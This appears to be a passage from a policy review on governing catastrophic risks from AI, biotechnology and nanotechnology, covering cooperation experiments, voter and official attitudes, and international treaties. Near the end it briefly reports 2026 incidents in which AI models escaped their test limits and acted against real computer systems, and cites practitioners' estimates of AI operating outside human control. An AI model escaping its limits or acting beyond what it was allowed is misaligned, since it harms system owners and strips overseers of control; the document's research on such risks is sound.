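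Narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold can restore cooperation. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was small and failed when it was large. Given the figures from their 2012 game, a player would gain from buying the last €1 chip only if the range were narrower than about 16 chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that players still contribute more under an uncertain threshold than under none.

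Negotiators on AI or pathogens face something like the uncertain version. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its makers lose control of it, or how much careless virology it would take to start a pandemic. A treaty could set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, but each party would know that the real danger point lay elsewhere and that slightly exceeding the cap would probably be harmless. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so a country that expects the others to join has a reason to join too.

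Cooperation is harder still when other people receive the benefit. In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013), groups of six players again had €40 per player and a target of €120. In some groups, success earned every player another €45, paid either the next day or seven weeks later. In others, the experimenters would spend the reward on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later. None of the 11 groups offered the trees reached the target, although one raised €116. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect.

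Jacquet treats the result as evidence that people discount the future, but the trees both delayed the benefit and gave it to strangers instead of the players. A perfectly patient but selfish player would also have paid nothing. The distinction matters for policy because impatience would undermine even measures that protect today's voters in ten years, while selfishness would mainly undermine measures that protect people not yet born.

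Governments differ from these players in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The students were anonymous, had equal resources and played once, whereas governments know one another, negotiate repeatedly and can punish a defector. Communication alone can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, though determined free riders did not change their behaviour. Governments also have to satisfy voters and lobbies, which the students did not.

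Contributions add up in all of the games, so the games fit problems like countries paying into a common vaccine fund better than problems where a single careless laboratory can undo everyone else's precautions.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians would have more reason to prevent disasters if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do, using American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared votes in about 3,100 counties with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings from one election to the next.

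Doubling disaster relief spending in a county raised the vote share of the president's party by an estimated 0.3 percentage points or so. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Yet preparedness was the better investment, since each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

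The $15 figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that if officials had already picked the most urgent projects, an additional dollar would have achieved less. Their title calls voters myopic, but they list several explanations that don't require short-sightedness. Voters may reward relief more because it goes to individuals and makes the news, while the benefits of a flood barrier are shared by everyone behind it and are harder to see or to credit to the president who built it.

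In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans directly about prevention, because election results don't show whether voters dislike it or never hear about it. They surveyed 2,932 people in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, first warning them that more spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, 69 per cent said the government should prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

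Gilens and colleagues gave respondents nine reasons to favour disaster prevention and ten to favour disaster relief, in random order. Support for putting prevention first fell only modestly after respondents had read the case for relief. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who were seeking re-election after raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

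These findings are compatible with the county data, despite the apparent contradiction, if voters value prevention but seldom notice it. Every respondent in the survey learned how much the governor had spent and on what. In an actual election, few people know that their county received money for flood protection, whereas those who received a relief cheque remember it.

Survey respondents can overstate their support for disaster preparedness, so Gilens and colleagues also examined referendum results. They found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that American state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with about 75 per cent of legislative referendums on all subjects. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only 11 measures, legislators choose what to put on the ballot, and some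 votes followed a recent disaster.

Voters may also fail to reward prevention because they doubt that it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, interviewed people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary parliamentary candidates whose records on preparedness and relief varied at random. Respondents rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they learned that preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. People who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed also became more willing to reward it, although Hartmann calls this evidence only suggestive.

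Some theorists attribute the preference for relief to a fear of corruption, since a dishonest politician can profit from building a dam nobody needs. Hartmann found no evidence for this in Malawi, and American respondents did not find it an especially persuasive reason. People's doubts seem to be about competence instead.

If so, global catastrophic risks are a hard case. A Malawian farmer can see within a year or two whether a new drainage channel works, but nobody can learn that way whether a rule on AI has prevented a catastrophe. People who believe flood barriers work may still doubt that software safety tests do.

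### What politicians think voters want

Politicians act on their impression of public opinion, and that impression may be wrong. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a national survey experiment on American state legislators and the public. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief, but legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. A policy brief on the study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief. When told what their state currently spent, members of the public wanted, on average, about six times as much for both preparedness and relief.

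It should be possible to overcome this obstacle, because a legislator can learn her constituents' views more easily than she can change them. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the American surveys, draws that conclusion in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on prevention, provided it is bipartisan, well explained and not wasteful. Those conditions are hard to meet for a rule that an industry opposes.

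Hatz and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, but a majority supported federal oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, though Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Local officials don't write national law, so their views are only a rough guide to what a national legislature would accept.

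### How people judge extinction

People may reason differently about extinction, which would happen only once, than about recurring disasters such as floods and storms. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Using a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked participants to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then judged whether going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than going from 80 per cent dead to extinction.

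Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was a far greater loss than the step from peace to near-extinction, because it would also end all future generations. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most disagreed with Parfit. Fewer than a quarter of Americans given the plain version of the question thought the second step was the greater loss. More people agreed with him when the victims were an animal species, when humanity died out without anyone being killed, or when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. If survival would lead to a very good future, most agreed that extinction was uniquely bad.

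This pattern suggests that people focus on immediate deaths and suffering, not that they firmly reject the interests of future people. It also limits what campaigners can achieve by appealing to concern for future generations. Many policies don't need that appeal, because a measure that prevents a pandemic from killing 80 per cent of humanity also protects people now alive. Measures that matter mainly after a near-total collapse, such as refuges for a few thousand survivors, are harder to win support for.

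### Opinion on the three technologies

Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, surveyed about 1,850 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some respondents received balanced information on its possible risks and benefits, and the rest received none. People with different cultural outlooks held similar views if they received no information. Among those who did receive it, people who favoured free markets and traditional authority saw more benefit, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility saw more risk.

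The experiment was about nanotechnology in general, so it does not show what people think of molecular manufacturing. But it suggests that broad agreement about an unfamiliar technology may not last through a public debate. Attitudes to natural disasters were more stable in the American surveys, probably because people were already familiar with disasters such as floods.

The evidence on biotechnology is strongest for pandemic preparedness. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had declined, support for prevention was almost the same whether the question mentioned natural disasters or public health disasters. In 2021, majorities of even the most sceptical groups had agreed that the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19. But voters who want more vaccines and better hospital plans do not necessarily want limits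 on research, and might even oppose them if they think risky experiments lead to vaccines.

Wiener's theory predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, and AI is one test of it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed in 2024. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Seventeen per cent of the public expected AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts.

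That is the reverse of what Wiener predicted, but it doesn't clearly refute him. Pew asked about AI's effects in general, which include lost jobs and false information as well as catastrophe. The specialists it surveyed build or study AI, and people who choose such work may be more optimistic about it than experts who assess risks for a living. Ordinary people can also picture AI easily because they use it, which fits Wiener's view that vivid dangers attract more worry. His prediction may therefore fail for chatbots but still hold for self-replicating nanomachines.

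The two groups barely differed on regulation. When asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the specialists chose not far enough. In a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported the same year that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

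These percentages measure different things. Gallup asked about data security, a familiar concern, as well as safety, and had people choose between rules and speed without mentioning that rules might raise prices or let a rival country take the lead. The Future of Life Institute asked about a technology that did not yet exist, and many people would say that anything should be proven safe first. Support might be lower if a poll named a particular licence, its cost and who would enforce it. Even so, all three surveys would have to be badly wrong if the public actually wanted AI left alone.

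### Why majority support need not produce law

A poll gives every respondent equal weight, but politicians care about the people whose votes might change. Suppose a constituency has 100,000 voters, of whom 70 per cent favour licensing frontier AI and 30 per cent oppose it. If only 1 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over it, a legislator who opposes licensing loses 700 votes. If 5 per cent of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry, a legislator who supports licensing loses 1,500, so she would lose fewer votes by siding with the minority.

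Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others, is therefore as important as support. Most polls measure it badly because the interviewer raises the subject. Gilens and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking people what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention, and 30 per cent brought up prevention. But the researchers had already raised the subject of disasters. A voter who thinks of prevention when asked about disaster spending may still choose a candidate based on wages or immigration.

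Elections also bundle issues. A voter who agrees with one candidate on AI and with another on taxes, schools and crime has to choose one of them. A referendum avoids this problem, which may be why disaster measures do well when voters decide on them separately. But most countries rarely hold referendums on technical regulation, and none can settle a treaty between states by a single popular vote.

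Even a legislator who wants a rule has to get it onto a crowded agenda, through committees and past a possible veto. Organised opponents need to block it at only one of these stages, and lobbying makes that easier. Public opinion influences legislators more after an accident, because voters are paying attention and legislators fear being blamed for delay. A government that has already drafted a rule can try to pass it then, although for the worst catastrophes that would be too late.

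## Interviews with officials and policy advisers

Officials and advisers influence a proposal's chances long before a legislature votes on it, by drafting it, estimating its cost and deciding which risks to bring to a minister's attention. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, asked 16 such people how well current arrangements deal with catastrophic risks from new technology, and what stands in the way of better ones. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. The others came from civil society and business.

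All 16 participants worked on AI or biotechnology, though some did not deal directly with catastrophic threats. Nathan and Hyams started with their own contacts and relevant organisations, then found others through referrals. This gave them access to very senior people but may have produced a group with similar outlooks. With so few participants, the study can show what some policymakers think but not how common each view is.

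The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes each and ran from late 2019 through 2020, some before Covid-19 and others during it. Participants answered open questions about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, current governance and the obstacles to improving it. Nathan and Hyams then labelled the ideas in each transcript and grouped the labels into broader themes, a method called thematic analysis. The four final themes were scepticism about existing arrangements, realism about politics, the influence of individual policymakers, and governance outside government.

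### Waiting for a disaster

Interviewees in both fields doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An interviewee who had written AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a major international crisis involving AI.

Several interviewees expected reform to come only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had changed how it thought about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

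The pandemic made at least one British research policy official think more about future threats. But the interview soon turned to practical lessons, such as avoiding red tape and stopping projects that the data no longer supported. Nathan and Hyams call this a "problem-solving mindset". It helps officials improve what they already do, but it can keep them from asking whether existing practices would be adequate in a much worse event.

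Experience with climate change suggests that disasters don't guarantee good policy. *Barriers to effective climate change mitigation* (Rickards, Wiseman and Kashima, 2014) reviews research on senior decision-makers in Western governments and multinational companies. *Out of the shadows*, a presentation of the same work by Rickards and Wiseman, explains that these people experience extreme weather at a distance, come to see it as normal or fail to connect it with climate change. When a crisis does prompt them to act, they may choose a quick fix or use the emergency as an excuse to bypass democratic procedures. A pandemic could similarly lead a government to stockpile masks without changing how it oversees dangerous research.

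### Power, money and time

The UN health specialist said that countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States would put their own citizens first, however many agreements they had signed, because they would otherwise face a backlash. Another participant with UN experience complained that, because member states control the UN's mandates and money, they undermine attempts to give other groups a role.

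Incentives inside institutions also favour the short term. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. Another participant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have to respond to member states' instructions, the news cycle and rival agencies competing for budgets.

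A former government researcher emphasised lack of time rather than power and incentives, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who have no time to think beyond the next task. This is a more hopeful explanation than rivalry between states, because extra staff would ease the shortage of time.

Some participants distrusted any system designed from above. The UN health specialist expected departments to fight over territory and concluded that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". Nathan and Hyams call this a "Burkean mood", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred gradual change to redesigning institutions from abstract principles. They found it more often among people who handled specific problems day to day. These people know how reforms go wrong, but they also have a stake in existing institutions, so their distrust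 is only modest evidence against new ones.

### Influence and the choice of words

Participants still thought that individuals could make a difference, especially early on. One said that "you can rarely make a difference on issues where political positions have already crystallised". Another described helping a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive. The change committed a significant sum to ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. The aide's boss, a member of Congress, neither understood the issue nor cared much about it. The story suggests that a change can take little effort when nobody opposes it, though the participant had a reason to take credit.

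Wording also matters when officials ask for money. If a health ministry requests funds for "preparedness", the treasury will want to know what that means and what return to expect. The UN health specialist pointed out that the term has no standard definition for budgeting.

Participants disagreed about whether the phrase "global catastrophic risk" is useful. One said it scares senior leaders and sounds far-fetched to officials who work on reducing risks, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within a few years they could use the phrase with a four-star general without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams think familiar policy terms are more likely to persuade officials, while the broader phrase may help raise public awareness.

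A later British campaign suggests that insiders can overestimate how much alarming language repels politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes introductory briefings she gave to UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She works for ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Staff and MPs warned her at first that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians eventually did. The first supporters were the hardest to win, but once 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues.

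This is a campaigner's own account, and signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting for a law that an industry opposes. The statement also attributed the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads, so signatories did not have to make the claim themselves.

### Hopes for governance outside government

Several participants saw more promise outside government than within it. A biotechnology policy expert wanted "supplementary spaces that create bridges between regulation and scientists". Others mentioned codes of conduct and the influence of investors such as pension funds and insurance companies. The head of a non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working with policymakers, because profit and academic tenure give them little reason to work on problems such as biosafety. The director of another organisation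 warned that strict rules in one place might lead businesses to move elsewhere.

These hopes depend on scientists being willing to help. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers, four-fifths of them in the United States. Many cared far more about research than about policy, which one senior AI researcher found boring and distressing. Another described a "brain drain" from Washington to California, as technical experts with some interest in policy went back to better-paid research.

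Researchers who did have ideas about governance often focused on fields close to their own. Nathan and Hyams call this "Collingridge misalignment", after the dilemma of regulating a technology too early or too late. The scientists who could steer a technology early take little interest in doing so, while those who worry about it work in other fields.

Some scientists would welcome outside rules. A leading biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us", whereas the policymakers had hoped that scientists would fill the gap in governance. Researchers also tended to look for reform beyond their own institutions. A senior academic who also worked in business, when pressed for ideas about making AI safer, suggested regulating large technology companies rather than changing the incentives in universities.

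### Neglect by oversight and entrenched neglect

Nathan and Hyams sorted the policymakers' answers into obstacles and opportunities at the micro, meso and macro levels. At the micro level, the policymakers named no new obstacles, but they saw opportunities in individual action and support for non-governmental organisations. The meso-level obstacles were short-term incentives, unhelpful policy language, the momentum of existing policies and the topic's tendency to slip off the agenda. Language and momentum were also opportunities, because clear terms can win funding and a programme is harder to stop once under way. At the macro level, the policymakers named economic and strategic competition as obstacles, and they named no opportunities.

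Nathan and Hyams left the entry for macro-level opportunities empty because any change would have to start with an individual or an institution, which belong to the other two levels. Individuals or institutions might still be able to reduce competition between states.

The lack of new micro-level obstacles is more suspect, because people seldom name their own habits as the problem. Rickards and Wiseman draw on a wide range of research about decision-makers to list obstacles of this kind, such as political loyalties, too much faith in technology, comfortable lives far from environmental damage, and narrow training in business, law or economics. Leaders tend to feel most constrained by the pressures closest to them, but they also help maintain the system that constrains them, sometimes unintentionally.

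The most useful idea in the study of policymakers is that governments neglect risks for two different reasons. Some neglect is an oversight: officials are busy and the topic falls off the agenda, even though no powerful group wants it ignored. Insiders can fix this. Other neglect is entrenched, because it results from economic and military competition or electoral pressure, and powerful groups have an interest in resisting change. Insiders cannot overcome this alone and would probably need wider support from politicians or voters.

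If a health ministry stops holding its yearly pandemic exercise because the official who ran it has retired, a colleague can restart it with a memo. A memo would not be enough if the government had cancelled the exercise to pay for hospital beds before an election.

The two causes can be hard to tell apart. An official who claims to have no time for a topic may be avoiding a fight with an industry, and may not admit this to an interviewer. One way to find out is to propose a remedy that takes little time or money and see who objects.

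The policymakers did not spontaneously propose commissioners for future generations, officials who would make legislators consider people not yet born. Nathan and Hyams suggest investigating whether policymakers avoid ideas that would reform their own institutions. They argue that anyone who proposes a commissioner must explain how the post would withstand the interests that now favour the short term.

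### Officials and AI in 2026

Nathan and Hyams finished their interviews before political interest in AI surged in 2023, and later interview studies do not fully update their findings. *Regulating Reality* (2025) draws on interviews with ten policymakers from North America and Europe, but it is about synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and *Virologist Opinions* cover more dangerous uses of technology, but they report scientists' views. Such samples can also be selective, as in the virology study, whose researchers approached 84 people and interviewed 21.

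For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey.

Lack of awareness was not the main problem in this group. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 per cent. Respondents who wrote about the subject said that no process existed for deciding how to respond to a warning sign, much as the AI policy author had feared in the earlier interviews.

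Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and to say what level of risk they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable, which is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the whole sample.

Officials may also see risks differently from the scientists whose help they need. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by how widely respondents agreed that AI increases the risk of biological weapons. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

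Some of the gaps respondents described could be closed without an international agreement. For example, they complained that the government has too little independent capacity to test AI systems, and Congress could fund more. Other problems look entrenched. Fifty-four per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and one predicted that safety would take "a back seat" to rapid development while domestic pressure to deregulate continued.

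Soon after the survey closed, events began to test the belief that reform comes only after a disaster. In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which AI models had escaped the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that, among other early official responses, members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Both steps could help establish what went wrong, but neither restricted what developers could do next.

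## Surveys of existing international law

The officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. Legal researchers have tested this doubt by comparing lists of dangers with the treaties, resolutions and international bodies that might apply to them.

The results of these surveys depend on what counts as coverage. Suppose a laboratory is making a strain of bird flu more contagious. A treaty covers this work in a loose sense if the virus falls within its subject matter. It covers the work in a stricter sense only if it binds the state where the laboratory operates, requires that state to do something specific, such as inspect the laboratory, and assigns someone to check that the state does so. Treaties cover many hazards only in the loose sense.

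### Wilson's review of the treaties

Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, concluded that countries were more or less free to develop all three technologies without practical safeguards. He considered nanotechnology and AI essentially unregulated by international law and treated them as future dangers. He focused his detailed analysis on bioengineering, which he thought already posed a catastrophic risk.

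The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity obliges its parties to regulate, manage or control the risks of using or releasing "living modified organisms" that could harm biodiversity, taking human health into account. Wilson argues that an engineered virus counts as such an organism and that laboratory work counts as using it. But the duty applies only "as far as possible and appropriate". The convention does not specify laboratory standards, staff training or monitoring, and it has no means of enforcement.

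The Cartagena Protocol, which supplements that convention, has more detailed rules, but they deal mainly with trade. Wilson reads the protocol as applying to activities that cross a border, whereas a dangerous experiment usually takes place within one country. The protocol covers more than he suggests, because Article 2 also requires parties to reduce the risks of developing and handling any modified organism. But that duty is as vague as the convention's, so his conclusion still holds.

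If a modified virus escapes, the Cartagena Protocol requires a government to notify the states it may affect, but notification would not prevent a catastrophe. Governments must also assess risks in advance, but each decides for itself which ones are acceptable. They already disagree about modified crops, which American farmers grow widely and many Europeans resist. With a contagious virus, one government's lenient decision could harm every other country. A supplementary agreement on liability, in force since 2018, deals mainly with damage that has already happened. It requires preventive steps only when damage is sufficiently likely, and any one experiment is unlikely to start a pandemic.

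Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the legality of research depends on its purpose. The convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a team may lawfully alter bird flu to help design a vaccine. It also bans helping others to obtain weapons, but allows peaceful scientific exchange, which can include publishing a dangerous method. In 2006 and 2011 the parties made non-binding calls for safer laboratories and codes of conduct.

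The environmental treaties concentrate on biodiversity and trade, and the weapons treaty concerns hostile purposes, so an accident during peaceful research falls outside the focus of both. Nanotechnology and AI are even further outside, because negotiators wrote these treaties for living organisms and biological agents.

Wilson also found that courts were poorly equipped to fill the gap. He cites lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that a few scientists feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An American appeals court dismissed one case because the plaintiff had shown only "potential adverse consequences" and not a credible threat of harm. The European Court of Human Rights also refused to halt the collider and gave no reasons. Most physicists thought the fear baseless, so the outcomes were probably right. But a court that requires a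 credible threat will tend to reject any case about an improbable catastrophe, however many people it might kill.

### The treaty Wilson proposed

Wilson considered amending the existing treaties but thought they would need radical changes. He preferred one new treaty for all three technologies, partly because he expected them to merge, and partly because strict rules in one country can drive work elsewhere. He mentions Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. The proposed treaty has seven elements:

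- **Precaution.** States would have to act once there were "reasonable grounds for concern", and a technology's supporters would then have to rebut them. If nobody could estimate the probability, states would still have to take affordable steps against the worst case.
- **A body of experts.** Scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would set rules, including permits and bans. A majority or two-thirds of the parties could overrule them.
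- **Review by courts.** Each state would set up a "science court" able to consider minority scientific opinion, or states would create an international court open to citizens.
- **Public participation.** The experts would have to invite comments before major decisions that were not urgent, and states and companies would report on safety.
- **Rules for scientists.** Researchers would receive safety training and follow a binding code of conduct, whether their money was public or private. Professional bodies like those for lawyers would punish violations.
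- **Secure laboratories.** Dangerous facilities would register internationally and accept inspections. Machines that make DNA would carry trackers and refuse to produce dangerous sequences.
- **Oversight of publications.** A committee could make scientists remove sensitive details from a paper, though not suppress it altogether.

This treaty would meet the strict test of coverage, but governments would have to let an international body regulate their laboratories and companies, and a majority of other states could impose amendments on them. Because the treaty combines the technologies, a state that objects only to the rules on AI would also have a reason to reject the rules on pathogens. Wilson accepts that states would probably not regulate widely against entirely speculative risks, so he makes the strongest duties depend on a finding by the experts.

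### Rhodes and Kemp's map

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) surveys more hazards and more kinds of governance. Written for the Global Challenges Foundation, it mostly describes arrangements as they stood around 2019. It includes expert networks and campaign groups as well as treaties, because some hazards are governed by little more than these networks and groups. For each hazard, it describes the "regime complex", meaning all the institutions that deal with the same international problem, and lists what the complex covers, what it misses and what needs attention.

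The survey covered AI, asteroid impacts, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), nuclear war, supervolcanic eruptions, unknown risks, and a combined category of pandemics and biological and chemical warfare. It treated inequality and ecological collapse separately, as conditions that make catastrophes more likely or more damaging. The list of hazards largely follows the foundation's 2018 report on global risks and does not include nanotechnology. The survey therefore provides no evidence about nanotechnology, and the omission shows how much such a survey's coverage depends on the initial choice of hazards.

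Rhodes and Kemp found that international law has clusters of rules on some catastrophic risks and large gaps on others, and that the rules are not concentrated on the greatest dangers. They estimate that supervolcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts about once every several hundred thousand. Yet a UN committee and several space agencies coordinate the search for asteroids, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk.

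International law covered biology broadly, through separate bodies for human, animal and plant health and rules on weapons, laboratories and trade, but capacity was weak. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no inspectors, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects facilities under the chemical weapons treaty, had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million.

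For AI, Rhodes and Kemp focused on cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They found no international rules directly governing the development of high-level machine intelligence. Companies and researchers had partly made up for this with voluntary safety work, but a 2017 survey of 45 projects trying to develop such AI found that only 15 were directly involved in safety research. An existing treaty on conventional weapons could be extended to autonomous ones, but the great powers had shown little interest in this.

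Even extensive legal coverage did not guarantee protection. Climate change had a framework treaty, two further agreements, a scientific panel and several funds, yet the estimates Rhodes and Kemp cite still put median warming by 2100 at about 2.6 to 3.5 °C. They attribute this partly to weak compliance mechanisms. The climate treaties also focus on average outcomes and have no procedure for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point, which has prompted proposals for "tail-risk treaties". Across all the hazards, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses or look for new dangers.

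### The three fields in late 2026

Governments have added several instruments since that survey, though none gives inspectors access to laboratories or AI developers.

| Field | Main international instruments | Do they bind? | Who is outside? | Does anyone verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | No dedicated treaty | No | Every state | No |
| Biotechnology | Biological Weapons Convention; Cartagena Protocol; Security Council resolution 1540; WHO pandemic agreement | The convention and protocol bind their parties, and the resolution binds all UN members. The pandemic agreement is not in force. | Convention: about ten states. Protocol: the United States and some others. Resolution: no UN member. Pandemic agreement: every state, until it opens for signature. | No inspectors under the convention or protocol. A Security Council committee reviews how states carry out the resolution.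 |
| Artificial intelligence | Council of Europe convention on AI; UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The convention binds states that ratify it, once it is in force. The panel and dialogue cannot make rules. | Convention: states that have not ratified it, including the United States and China. Panel and dialogue: open to all UN members. | Parties to the convention report on their own conduct. No inspections. |

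Existing treaties cover some uses of nanotechnology. Rhodes and Kemp note that parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties regard these treaties as covering all relevant scientific advances. A new poison made with nanotechnology would therefore fall under the chemical treaty if it were intended as a weapon, but a swarm of tiny machines that used no poison or biological agent would probably fall under neither treaty.

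In biology, resolution 1540 has the widest reach. The UN Security Council adopted it in 2004 to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It does little to address accidents in lawful laboratories.

The pandemic agreement is the most important addition. The World Health Assembly, the meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted it in May 2025 to strengthen prevention, preparedness and response. The Assembly left one of the hardest questions, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex. WHO (2026) describes a system that would give access to pathogen samples and genetic sequences and share the benefits "on equal footing". A country that sends samples abroad wants some assurance that it will be able to get the resulting vaccines. This dispute predates the agreement. Rhodes and Kemp recall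 that the international sharing of flu samples broke down in 2006 and 2007, after which WHO developed a separate framework for pandemic influenza.

In March 2026 WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed another round of talks on the annex, and on 1 May WHO (2026) reported that they still needed more time. The Assembly then extended the work until its 2027 meeting or an earlier special session, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. A survey that records only adoption would therefore count the gap as closed in 2025, when the agreement was adopted, even though it does not yet bind any state.

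The Council of Europe convention, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). It aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must consider whether to suspend or ban uses they judge incompatible with those aims. The drafters deliberately kept the principles general, and the treaty does not specifically address human extinction. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel to assess evidence and the dialogue for governments to discuss policy. Both could help governments agree on the facts, but neither deals with military AI or limits what anyone may build.

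### What a map leaves out

Surveys of international law can show what states have promised, but not whether they comply. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued to make biological weapons. Verification makes cheating easier to detect but does not guarantee a response. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections.

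Surveys of international law leave out most national rules, such as laboratory licences and funders' conditions. They can also overstate protection when a state ratifies a treaty but never passes the laws to carry it out.

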